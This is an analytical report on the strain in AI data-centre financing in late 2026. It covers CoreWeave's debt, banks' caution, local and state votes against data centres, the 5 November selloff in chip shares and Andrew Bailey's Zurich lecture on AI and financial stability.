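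Bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default on its obligations, according to the New York Times. Traders on Polymarket, a betting site, put the chance of bankruptcy at 17% before December 2027 and 27% by 2029. The gap between the bond and betting figures is smaller than it looks, because the bond figure probably covers a longer period, and it includes the extra return investors demand for bearing the risk.

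CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff in a memo that markets can "misunderstand and act irrationally" and that the company's signed orders were more than enough to cover its debts. Those orders totalled $103.7 billion at the end of June. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns CoreWeave shares, told Edwards that customers such as Microsoft had to pay whether or not they used the computing. That helps answer the fear that customers will leave, but it is less reassuring about whether the money will arrive in time to pay the debts. CoreWeave expected 41% of the orders, about $42.5 billion, to become revenue by the end of 2028, and it has to pay for power, rent and staff out of that before it pays lenders.

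Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, told the Financial Times that the debt didn't worry him at all. He said that if the company stopped building, it would immediately have strongly positive cash flow. That may be right, but its chips would keep ageing and it would need new ones to keep its customers. The three co-founders had sold about $2 billion of their shares in 2026, which McBee described as diversifying their personal wealth. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to CoreWeave and owns some of its shares, said that CoreWeave needed no rescue and that its cost of capital was falling. The cost may have been falling for loans backed by contracts, but it plainly wasn't for the unsecured bonds.

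Owen (2026) noted in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* that the bond's yield passed 16% in early November, just after the price of the company's default swaps reached a record. On 10 November Intrator said that CoreWeave would not sell unsecured debt at such yields and did not need to. It would rely on contract loans, supplier credit and its own cash, plus about $9 billion that customers were to pay in advance over the next three months. The plan avoids the 15% loans but makes CoreWeave more dependent on customers willing to pay for computing long before they get it.

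### Which borrowers lenders turned against

Three banks that had helped to finance some of the largest AI projects, Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG, had become more cautious about data-centre loans by early October. 董 cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, which relied on unnamed sources. Jamie Dimon later confirmed that JPMorgan, which he runs, was tightening credit, according to Mills (2026) in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic reality*. At the end of October, the head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector. A bank in that position may turn away a sound borrower simply because it already holds so many similar loans.

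In September, Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl company that was building a campus for it in New Mexico, because the electricity was going to arrive late. Such a notice claims that events outside a company's control excuse it from its obligations. Someone familiar with the project's $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would still have to pay its rent, but by mid-October the loan was trading at prices that suggested stress. Lenders to other projects began to read their leases more closely, because a tenant's promise to pay for 15 years is worth less if the tenant can argue that a delay in getting power cancels it.

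Bond sales are firmer evidence than bankers' remarks because the prices are on record. Morgan Stanley counted four sales of junk bonds for data centres between July and early October. All four were priced below face value, compared with three of the previous ten, though four is a small sample. The largest discount was on bonds from CleanSpark, the developer building for Meta. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, raising about $35 million less than it has to repay, and also had to agree to repay the principal in stages. Meta's good credit no longer satisfied investors who worried about whether the building would open on time.

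AI companies worldwide issued $23 billion of debt in September, compared with $113 billion in June, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cited. The 80% fall may reflect lenders' caution, but borrowers may also have chosen to wait, and the June total appears unusually large against the Bank of England's count of $450 billion by early September. By the end of October, Microsoft and SpaceX had raised $65 billion of debt between them. The table, drawn from reports by Ma, 董, Mills and Parekh, shows how differently companies fared when they sought funding between August and October.

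| Company | What it sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Debt | Raised $25 billion |
| SpaceX | Debt | Raised $40 billion |
| CleanSpark, building for Meta | Bonds | Raised $2.3 billion at 7.875%, at a discount of 1.5% |
| Zenith Arc, building for the trading firm Jane Street | Bonds | Sold them at a discount of 0.5%; the yield rose afterwards |
| OpenAI | $30 billion in a funding round | Cut its target to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion |
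| Firmus, a neocloud | Share listing at over $30 billion | Shelved it |
| SB Energy, building for OpenAI | Share listing at $50 billion | Put it on hold |

The three worst results were in funding rounds and share listings, not loans. In early October, according to 董, no large debt deal had yet collapsed, and developers were accepting worse terms to keep building. At the end of the month, Bank of America's analysts still thought capital was ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects guaranteed by a supplier. Despite its good credit, Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and said it was prudent to do so "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If the strongest companies hurry to raise money for that reason, less is left for the others.

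Even strong companies paid somewhat more to borrow. By early October 2026, the spread on hyperscalers' bonds had widened by about 0.25 percentage points that year, compared with 0.04 for good-quality companies in general. That is about half the widening Bank of America had measured by 9 November, if the two measures are comparable. At least part of the increase therefore came before the midterm elections. The price of default swaps on Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX also rose sharply in late October, to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities warned clients that technology giants could suffer too, because they backed so many other companies' projects, but it did not predict a credit crunch.

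Private lenders seldom publish their terms, so much less is public about private credit. 金融界 reported that bankers were finding it harder to pass the risk of AI loans on to insurers and other investors, and that some bonds and loans for AI construction now yielded more than 10%. Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone, three of the largest private lenders, stressed the length of their tenants' leases. In the same week the rating agency Moody's pointed to construction setbacks and to loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Long leases protect a lender against a tenant who wants to leave, but they help less if the building isn't finished when the loan has to be refinanced.

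The evidence that lenders refused loans is anecdotal. 董 and Mills name banks that grew more careful but no borrower that a bank turned away. A regular survey of loan officers would be a better measure of how common refusals were than remarks from a few banks. The evidence that weaker borrowers paid more is much stronger because it comes from bond prices.

Political opposition to data centres was already part of lenders' caution before the elections. A week before the vote, Coen (2026), in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective*, cited opposition to development as well as doubts about data centres as investments. Asthana (2026), in *AI credit boom shifts focus to infrastructure bottlenecks*, reported that lenders in Asia also named permits and power shortages among their main risks. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reported one data firm's count of at least 47 large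 US projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Credit was under strain before the elections, but lenders were partly pricing in the same local opposition that voters then expressed.

### Would the spending pay?

Klaas Knot, a former president of the Dutch central bank and Bailey's predecessor as chair of the FSB, spoke at the same Shanghai conference as Kohn. He said he would watch how much of the AI boom relied on debt, because such a risky investment needs owners who can absorb losses. The figures he had seen were around a third. Based on history, he thought this was a minimum, since companies also make commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets. Meta's promise to rent the Hyperion campus is one example. Knot thought a market correction was possible at some point and expected it to spread quickly, because American consumers' spending had become so sensitive to their wealth.

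Most of the doubters used an estimate that Gartner, a research firm, made on 14 October. It calculated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital expenditure and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expected them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, about 42% of that. The comparison may overstate the problem. A data centre that opens in 2029 has decades to earn back the cost of its building, though not of its chips, and Meta can profit from AI through better-targeted advertising without selling AI. Gartner also predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. Some of them could be taken over rather than go bankrupt, in which case lenders might be repaid in full.

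Doubts also grew about the revenue that AI companies already had. According to the financial site 华尔街见闻, a report at the end of September put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) at nearly $70 billion, and Oracle's shares rose by more than 8% at one point. In October Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the true figure was about $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for OpenAI's models and the cloud company keeps $30, the higher figure includes $100 and the lower one $70.

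OpenAI had lost no customers, and demand for its models was the same under either method, but it pays its data-centre bills from the money it receives. SB Energy had $430 billion of contracted future revenue, most of it from OpenAI, and had not yet completed any data centres. OpenAI is also one of CoreWeave's main customers. Lenders to both companies face more risk from a tenant with $50 billion of revenue than from one with $70 billion, particularly if that tenant is also struggling to raise money from investors.

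Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI company Reflection AI, said that businesses might need one or two decades to redesign their work around AI. AI would still be a great success if they took that long, but most of the loans fall due sooner.

The optimists had evidence too. Mills reported that revenue at Anthropic, a large buyer of computing, grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter and that its free cash flow turned positive. But Anthropic had also promised to spend more than $500 billion on computing in the years ahead, according to 董, and one good quarter doesn't show that it can pay. The chipmaker TSMC's results pointed to strong demand, and analysts expected earnings across the S&P 500 to rise by more than 30% in the quarter, driven by the large AI companies. Parekh thought the data centres would probably get built, but more slowly and with more careful financing.

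Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed out that for three years investors had taken one sign of weakness after another as the end of the boom, and that shares had reached new highs each time. He regarded CoreWeave's unsecured debt as the riskiest part of a risky business, not as a guide to the rest. This record should make anyone wary of predicting the peak. It is less reassuring about debt, because a share price can recover from a bad month, but a company that cannot refinance a loan when it falls due may not get another chance. Greenhaus did not expect every AI company to keep finding money as rates rose, but he couldn't say whether the breaking point was October's rates or another quarter or half a percentage point higher.

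## The fall in technology shares on 4 and 5 November and its causes

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, after a campaign in which data centres had become a national issue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, cited an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. However, Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, noted that one issue rarely decides a statewide race and that voters also cared about the cost of groceries and fuel, corruption and the conduct of immigration agents.

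Resistance to data centers had been growing for months. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 October that developers in Texas now had to seek communities' consent, which they had seldom needed before.

### What the votes could stop

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Stanciuc counted measures in ten states, while Ruddock counted them in thirteen. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributed the results to worries about electricity bills, land use and local control.

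The Ohio measures set zoning rules, challenged decisions to rezone land or amended city charters, according to Ruddock. A charter is a city's basic law, and a council usually can't change it without another vote of residents, so a ban in a charter can outlast the officials who wanted it. Edgewater, Florida, also put a ban in its charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it, but the recall did not cancel the project.

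Each measure applies to only one town, and a developer can look for land in the next town, so forty local defeats stop few data centres directly. They matter more as a guide to how other towns might vote, which a lender would want to know before funding a site that still needs permits.

State governments can stop far more. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an "immediate moratorium" on new data-centre approvals until the legislature passed protections for residents. About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built in Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The protections Hinojosa wants cover water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027, Stanciuc reported. She takes office on 19 January, so the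 pause would last about five months if the legislature acts in time. The legislature meets in regular session only every second year, so if it passes nothing in 2027, the pause could last until 2029 unless she calls a special session or lifts it.

Part of this threat predated the election. By August Abbott had announced a moratorium of his own, and critics responded that state rules required legislation, according to KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, adds that his office had stopped answering developers' emails. Investors therefore already knew that Texas might stop issuing permits, and learned on election night that the halt was unlikely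 to end with the campaign.

Hinojosa's power over the industry also has limits. No single state office decides whether a Texas project goes ahead, and local officials may resist a sweeping ban. CadNews' *Hinojosa vows to protect Texas citizens from data centers* (6 November) reported that Brian Harrison, a Republican state representative, wanted the legislature to cut the governor's emergency powers before she took office. Her pledge covers new approvals, so it need not stop two of the largest sites, which were already under construction: Stargate Frontier (1,820 megawatts) and Nexus Hubbard (a planned 6,400 megawatts, mostly for Anthropic). Sites of that size may still need more permits as they grow.

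The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, had also called for pauses. Georgia's Democrats won control of the state's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates electricity companies, so it could make power more expensive for data centres without banning them.

Goldman Sachs estimated that week that about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity, measured in megawatts, was in states likely to restrict data centres, Stanciuc reported. World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) reported the same week that 41% of planned sites were in states whose new governor favoured a pause. Neither figure is a forecast of how much would go unbuilt, because a governor may settle for stricter rules and many of the sites may already have their permits.

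Congress was a smaller danger to construction. From January, the new majority can summon company bosses to hearings, but President Trump can veto its bills. Keith Parker, a strategist at the bank UBS, expected the main near-term effect to come from state regulation, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*.

### Trading on 4 and 5 November

Oreskovic wrote that shares rallied on Wednesday 4 November, while Reuters described a broad technology selloff. Kiplinger's closing prices support Oreskovic on the market as a whole. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 3%, its best day after a midterm election since 1982. Nine of the eleven sectors gained, including technology.

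The fall, which Reuters called a selloff, was confined to companies that supply or run AI data centres. CoreWeave lost 9.9%, the developer Applied Digital 6.7% and Nvidia 3.2%, and a fund that holds chip shares lost 2.8%. But Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival, gained 1% after reporting strong demand from data centres. Reuters noted that the hyperscalers had "defied" the selling.

The next day's fall began in Asia. South Korea's Kospi index lost 5.3%, with the memory-chip makers SK Hynix down 9.4% and Samsung down 7.6%, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). In Tokyo, Advantest, which makes equipment for testing chips, fell 15%. Markets with few AI companies mostly rose. Hong Kong gained 3.7%, India 2.8% and Australia 2.6%, and London was up 1% in early trading. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote,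 thought European and Chinese investors hoped that a Democratic Congress would press for lower tariffs.

US trading on Thursday 5 November started calmly. A few minutes after opening, the S&P 500 was down 0.4% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%, while the Dow was up. Most US shares rose during the morning but then lost those gains. With an hour left, the S&P 500 was down 3.6% and the Nasdaq 4.5%, according to KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). They closed down 4.4% and 5.5%. The Nasdaq's loss was about twice the 2.6% that ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) recorded for the worst day of October's slide. Forced selling by investors who had borrowed to buy shares, which the Bank of England had feared, could explain why the fall deepened through the day, but so could ordinary alarm.

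Wall Street lost about $3.2 trillion in market value. The narrower Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, put the index's share of the $3.2 trillion loss at roughly $2.3 trillion, and Reuters later put it at $2.5 trillion. Nvidia alone lost more than $400 billion, about an eighth of the Wall Street total.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, closed down 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day since March 2020. Reuters had reported earlier in the day that it was down as much as 11.2%. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 had their worst day since April 2025, when Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. Oreskovic's headline called this the biggest technology selloff since Covid, which is true only of chipmakers.

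The table combines figures from Kiplinger, Stanciuc, Reuters and the Associated Press's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The two-day changes are calculated from these figures, and a dash means that a figure is missing.

| | 4 November | 5 November | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |
| Nebius (neocloud) | – | −15% (intraday) | – |
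| Applied Digital (developer) | −6.7% | over −14% (intraday) | about −20% |
| AMD (chips) | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| GE Vernova (turbines) | – | −7.5% | – |
| Constellation Energy (electricity) | – | −3% (intraday) | – |
| Alphabet (hyperscaler) | +3.2% | −2% to −4% | −1% to +1% |
| Amazon (hyperscaler) | +6.1% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +4% |
| Microsoft (hyperscaler) | +6.7% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +5% |
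| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4.2% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Dow | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% |

Over the two days, the Dow hardly moved and at least two of the hyperscalers rose. Amazon's shares were reportedly still above their election-day price on 9 November, when the market rebounded.

Going into Friday 6 November, the Nasdaq Composite was in a correction, 11.9% below its October record. The closing levels imply that it was already about 8% below the record on 3 November, so about two thirds of the decline came before any votes were counted in the election. The 4.2% fall over the next two days would not have been a correction on its own.

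### Estimates of the damage to construction

On 5 November, as analysts began to estimate the effects of the election results, UBS said that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028, Reuters reported. The estimate depends on the pauses happening and lasting long enough to affect sites due two years later. The capacity at risk would not necessarily be lost. If the Texas pause ended in mid-2027, many of the affected sites might open a few months late, some of them still in 2028.

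Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, or 80 to 100 sites, to disappear from companies' plans. Up to 20%, or as many as 200 sites, could face a much longer regulatory process. The World Socialist Web Site counts 248 planned sites in Texas alone, so Ives was assuming that most projects in the states most opposed to them would survive. Counting sites can also mislead, because losing Nexus Hubbard would matter far more than losing a dozen small buildings.

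Ives now expected capital expenditure growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Chipmakers depend on that growth, so an earlier peak may be worse for them than the lost sites.

Hyperscalers might build abroad instead. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 4 November that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was now considering sites in other countries. Neither the UBS estimate nor Ives's includes such sites, because both cover only the United States. A data centre moved from Texas to another country would still need Nvidia's chips, but the move would delay the project and the developer in Texas would lose the work.

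Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, which rent computing power to it. Reuters' account of the report does not give Microsoft's motive. Investors could take the news as a sign that Microsoft doubted whether the companies would deliver on time or had the money to finish, but a customer might also check more closely because permits had become uncertain or because it was spending more. The report probably had little effect of its own on share prices. Nebius and IREN each fell by more than 14% during the day, compared with 12% for CoreWeave, which the report did not name, but Applied Digital and Cipher Digital, also unnamed, fell just as far as IREN.

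### Testing the explanations against who fell most

If investors mainly feared limits on building data centres, shares in companies that develop new data centres or sell equipment for them should fall most, whether or not those companies have debts. Companies that already own a lot of computing capacity should fall less, because limits would make that capacity scarcer. Foreign chip suppliers should fall along with American ones.

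Most of the falls fit this explanation. AMD doesn't borrow to build data centres and its current business was good, yet it fell more than CoreWeave on 5 November. GE Vernova, which depends on orders for new power plants, fell more than Constellation, whose plants are already built. Advantest and SK Hynix fell heavily in Asia while neighbouring markets rose. The hyperscalers, which own the most computing capacity, fell less than the S&P 500.

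The election results do not easily explain the timing of the fall. They were known before trading opened on 4 November, yet investors still bought AMD that day. If the vote reduced AMD's value by a sixth, the shares should not have taken a day and a half to fall. Oreskovic thought the results affected investors more on 5 November, as early signs of changed business conditions appeared, such as Powell McCormick's remarks and Ives's note. Relief at a clear election result may also have masked the damage on 4 November. Apple, which has no data-centre programme comparable to Amazon's, rose by 5.3% that day, which suggests that investors were buying large companies in general. Both explanations are plausible, but such explanations are easy to find after the event.

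Ives's figures give a rough idea of how large a fall the limits alone could justify. A chipmaker whose whole future profit comes from planned American data centres would lose 10% of that profit for good and receive another 20% a year late. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a profit delayed by a year is worth 9% less. The chipmaker's value would therefore fall by 10% plus a fifth of 9%, or about 12%, almost exactly what the Philadelphia index lost.

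The match is partly luck. Real chipmakers also sell to other countries and to data centres that are already open, and some of the lost orders would move abroad, so on these figures the justified fall is smaller than 12%. But 10% was Ives's low estimate, and if all the capacity that UBS considered at risk were lost for good, the justified fall would be much larger. Limits on building could explain most of the fall in chip shares only if investors expected the new governors to do roughly what they had promised.

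If **expensive or scarce finance** caused the fall, the heaviest borrowers should have fallen most and companies with large profits least. This broadly matches what happened over the two days, when CoreWeave and Applied Digital lost about a fifth of their value while Amazon and Microsoft gained.

The record price of CoreWeave's default swaps on 5 November is weaker evidence of a panic about credit than it seems, because a halt in construction would also raise the price. CoreWeave needs new sites to open on time to turn its signed orders into revenue, so a halt makes default more likely even if no lender has changed its terms. Chipmakers' shares as a group also fell further than CoreWeave's that day, whereas a sudden panic about credit would normally hit the borrower harder than its suppliers.

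General interest rates did not rise either. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell on both days, from about 4.95% before the election to 4.84% at Thursday's close. Lower yields normally help technology shares. If financing caused the fall, investors must have worried about the extra interest that AI companies pay, or about whether anyone would lend to them at all. No large lender is known to have withdrawn from AI that Thursday.

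Finance explains the previous month's falls much better than those of 4 and 5 November. Reuters reported that CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record on 6 October. CoreWeave's shares must have fallen by at least 37% before the election, after allowing for their losses on 4 and 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 8% over the same period. The obvious reason for such a large gap is the weeks of trouble over CoreWeave's debts.

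Some of that earlier fall may also have had political causes. Abbott stopped permits in September, and lenders were already citing local opposition as one reason for caution. An investor who sold CoreWeave in mid-October because a site might open late was worrying about both permits and loans.

**Doubts about profits** would hurt any company whose value depends on AI earning a lot of money, but little happened on 4 or 5 November to increase them. AMD's results pointed to strong demand, and Thursday's economic news, if it mattered, was good, with fewer claims for unemployment benefits and faster productivity growth than economists had expected. If investors had suddenly concluded that AI would never be profitable, the hyperscalers' hundreds of billions of dollars of spending would have looked wasted, and a fall of 2% to 4% in their shares would be surprisingly small, although their other businesses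 would have limited the loss.

These doubts could also help explain why Amazon's shares rose on 4 November while Nvidia's fell. Investors had sold the hyperscalers' shares in October because the companies planned to spend so much. Someone who thinks Amazon is building too many data centres might welcome voters who stop it from building some, and the same vote would then raise Amazon's shares and lower Nvidia's. Apple's gain is a reason not to give this explanation much weight, since it can't have come from relief about a building programme.

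Finally, if **prices that had already risen far** caused the fall, the shares that had gained most should have fallen most, whatever business the companies are in. Memory chips are the best example. Sandisk lost 22% on 5 November and Western Digital 17%, and the Financial Times, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, counted both among the market's best performers of the year. Nvidia, which sells to the same data centres, lost less than half as much as Sandisk. Its shares had gained only about 7% in 2026 before then, after rising nearly thirteenfold over the previous three years. Memory makers may also have fallen further because memory prices drop quickly when customers order a little less than expected.

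High prices can help explain why one political setback reduced share prices so much, though not why investors sold on a particular Thursday. If a share price already assumes many years of fast growth, a small cut to the expected growth removes a large part of the share's value. Ted Parkhill, who runs the investment firm Incline, said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". He had no doubt AI would be transformative but did not think every AI share was priced appropriately.

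Not all of Thursday's losses had to do with data centres, and some investors seem to have sold shares in companies with political enemies. Tesla, which mainly sells cars, fell 10.8%, and SpaceX, which does have data centres, fell 9.1%. Elon Musk, who heads both companies, had donated heavily to Republicans, and the Associated Press named him among the possible targets of investigations by the new Congress.

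Journalists weighed the causes differently. The Associated Press's closing report put borrowing costs and talk of a bubble first, as worries that had moved AI shares for months, and described the elections as "another challenge". Oreskovic attributed the selling to the election results. The World Socialist Web Site, a Marxist publication that expects capitalism to produce such crises, argued that fear of restrictions was more a catalyst than the fundamental cause. The prices fit an explanation that combines these causes. The vote best explains why chipmakers fell so hard that week, and the chip index's 12% fall on 5 November would be very hard to explain without it. But the same vote would probably have caused a smaller fall in June, when CoreWeave could still borrow at under 10% and its shares had not yet halved. Two days of prices are not enough to determine how many of the 5.5 percentage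 points the Nasdaq lost were due to each cause.

### How building limits and scarce finance reinforce each other

If a state stops issuing permits for six months, a developer that has already drawn part of its construction loan owes interest throughout, with no rent coming in. If its owners can't find the money, the lender may hold back the next instalment, which would delay the building's opening further.

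Other lenders notice and toughen their terms in states such as Georgia, where a pause is still only a possibility. Developers there then need more profitable leases, and some projects are no longer worthwhile even though no government has blocked them. MIT Technology Review made a similar point after the vote, according to Newsroom America. Possible moratoriums added to fears that construction would stall when lenders were already choosier about projects.

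Scarce credit, in turn, makes permit delays more harmful. A hyperscaler can wait half a year for a permit, but a neocloud with loans due in 2027 may not be able to, and may have to cancel the project. Scarce credit also leaves developers less money to win over the neighbours. Hinojosa, for example, wanted data-centre companies to hire licensed union workers, and other states may ask them to pay more towards the power grid. A developer that borrows at 7% might accept such terms and build, but at 12% or 15% it may have no money left to meet them.

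From there the losses can spread to chipmakers through lost orders and loan guarantees, and then to investors who borrowed to buy chipmakers' shares. None of these steps is certain and most take months, but investors try to anticipate them, so share prices can fall in an afternoon.

Limits on building could also ease the strain on some borrowers. If fewer data centres open in 2028, the owners of existing ones can charge higher rents, which makes their loans safer. Fewer projects also mean fewer new bonds, and the number of AI bonds on offer was one reason their yields had risen. A company with finished buildings, permits and paying tenants might therefore find it easier to borrow after the vote than before. CoreWeave had many sites in operation and should have gained something from this, but the record price of its default swaps suggests that investors thought it had more to lose from its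 unfinished sites.

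## What Bailey said in Zurich on 9 November

Bailey spoke at the University of Zurich on the evening of Monday 9 November, while US shares were recovering some of the previous week's losses. His official subject was the independence of central banks, their freedom to make decisions without orders from politicians. He also discussed AI, both as a support for the UK economy and as a danger to financial stability.

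*Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations* (Alencar, 2026) describes a lecture focused on AI's threat to financial stability. The lecture sounds broader in *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports that Bailey also defended financial regulation, discussed the wars in Europe and the Middle East, and said that independent central banks had to serve and answer to the whole population. Neither article attributes to him any remark about the fall in technology shares, data-centre loans or the lenders behind them, and Alencar mentions the fall only as background. News articles leave a lot out, so this is weak evidence that Bailey avoided the subject, but his argument as reported did not depend on it.

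### A lecture arranged by July

The Swiss Institute of International Studies (SIAF, from its German initials) hosted the lecture. By 26 July, it had announced the date, time and room, and said that Bailey would assess Europe's economic challenges. By 30 October, four days before the US elections, SIAF's page about the speaker, *Andrew Bailey*, gave the title "Central Bank Independence in Today's World" and a short summary that did not mention AI. The Bank of England lists the text as published at 17:25 London time, five minutes before the lecture was due to start.

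Bailey therefore did not arrange the lecture in response to the fall. He could have revised his text over the weekend that followed, but the announcements don't show whether he did. SIAF said in its summary that he would discuss "the challenges of the current environment", which could cover almost anything. But he had made most of his points about AI before the fall, so he could have included them without a last-minute revision.

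He had also been speaking about central bank independence all year. In April, he told an audience in New York that the concept was incomplete and therefore more open to challenge (Bailey, 2026, *Central bank independence*). In September, he argued that central banks exist to protect stable money and a resilient financial system, and that they do this by keeping key decisions away from short-term political pressure while remaining accountable (Bailey, 2026, *The institutional form of independent central banks*).

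That second purpose may explain why Bailey discussed AI shares in a lecture on independence. A central bank that protects the financial system has to be free to say that a popular boom could end badly. EconoTimes reported that Bailey said decisions about protecting the system faced louder lobbying and more sharply defined interests than decisions about interest rates. A tougher capital rule can cost a few banks a great deal, and they can afford to lobby against it, whereas a rise in interest rates spreads its cost thinly across millions of borrowers.

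### Was AI helping the UK economy?

Bailey said AI investment helped explain why UK activity had held up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He named business services as one area it was supporting. He did not say how much companies had invested or how much growth had resulted. He had made the general point in mid-October, Central Banking reported.

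Business services include law, accounting, consulting and engineering. AI investment could help firms in these fields in two ways. Clients may pay them to install AI systems or to plan and negotiate new data centres, in which case the benefit lasts only as long as the spending. Or the firms may buy AI themselves and get more work done with the same staff, a benefit that could last much longer. Either would fit Bailey's remark as reported.

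The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes output by industry and business investment by type of asset. These figures show whether business services grew faster than the rest of the economy and whether companies spent more on computers and software. They don't separate AI from other uses, since a new server may run an AI model or a payroll. The ONS also asks businesses whether they use AI, but a firm that uses it may not have produced more as a result. A better test would compare AI users with similar firms that don't use it, though the firms that adopted AI first may already have been growing faster.

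Heavy investment in AI can also add little to UK activity if much of the spending goes on imports. If a British company spends £100 million on a data centre, including £60 million on chips made abroad, investment rises by £100 million. Statisticians subtract the imports, so gross domestic product (GDP) rises by only £40 million.

The effect may also be too small to see in the national totals. If business services made up a tenth of the economy and AI raised their output by 1%, GDP would be 0.1% higher. A routine revision to the figures could be that large, so even if Bailey were right, nobody could confirm it from GDP alone.

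Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, had warned against this kind of explanation at the Shanghai conference in October. He said the world economy had done better than people feared over the past two years, and that AI had become the all-purpose answer whenever a forecast failed, 第一财经 reported. He advised caution until economists understood how AI produced the effect. His objection applies to Bailey's claim, because "better than expected" depends on the forecast as well as the economy. The UK could have beaten its forecasts with little help from AI if the energy shock did less damage than economists expected.

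Bailey at least made his claim easier to test by naming an industry. The claim would look doubtful if business services turned out to have grown no faster than industries with little AI investment. One speaker in Shanghai gave estimates for Europe, saying that AI-related investment had grown by about 10% and that AI accounted for roughly a quarter of credit growth. Those figures are not specific to Britain, and lending is easier to measure than the output it finances.

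Bailey also repeated his hope that AI, digital technology and robotics could raise sustainable growth in many economies. He contrasted this with wars, which push up prices while reducing activity. A year earlier, in *Remarks*, Bailey (2025) told a banking seminar in Washington that the nature of economic shocks had changed. He said monetary policy is best suited to changes in demand when supply is fairly stable. Raising interest rates can reduce spending, but it can't replace lost oil supplies. If AI lets an economy produce more with the same workers, it eases a supply problem that interest rates can't solve.

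The productivity gains might take years, whereas any help from investment spending comes immediately. If falling AI shares led companies to invest less, Britain could lose that spending before productivity rose much. The risk Bailey warned about could therefore also undermine his good news about the UK economy.

### Returns that are too small or too late

Bailey described several ways the boom could disappoint investors. The simplest was that AI might be useful but still earn too little to justify what they had paid. According to Alencar, he said that markets overvalue "uncertain future returns" and treated this as part of the risk-taking that investment requires.

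Bailey had good reason to call bubble spotting "an imprecise science", because it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether investors overestimated a company's chances. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of earning $1,000 and otherwise earns nothing. Ignoring any delay, it is worth $300. Investors who believe the chance is 50% will pay $500, two thirds more than it is worth. If the company succeeds, they will look wise, but nobody can tell from one outcome which estimate was right.

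Returns could also be as large as investors hope but come later. Bailey's example was electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories made their largest productivity gains from electricity only around the 1920s, after owners had redesigned production around electric motors. Bailey saw good reasons to believe that the world moved faster now, but thought AI might still take longer than markets expected.

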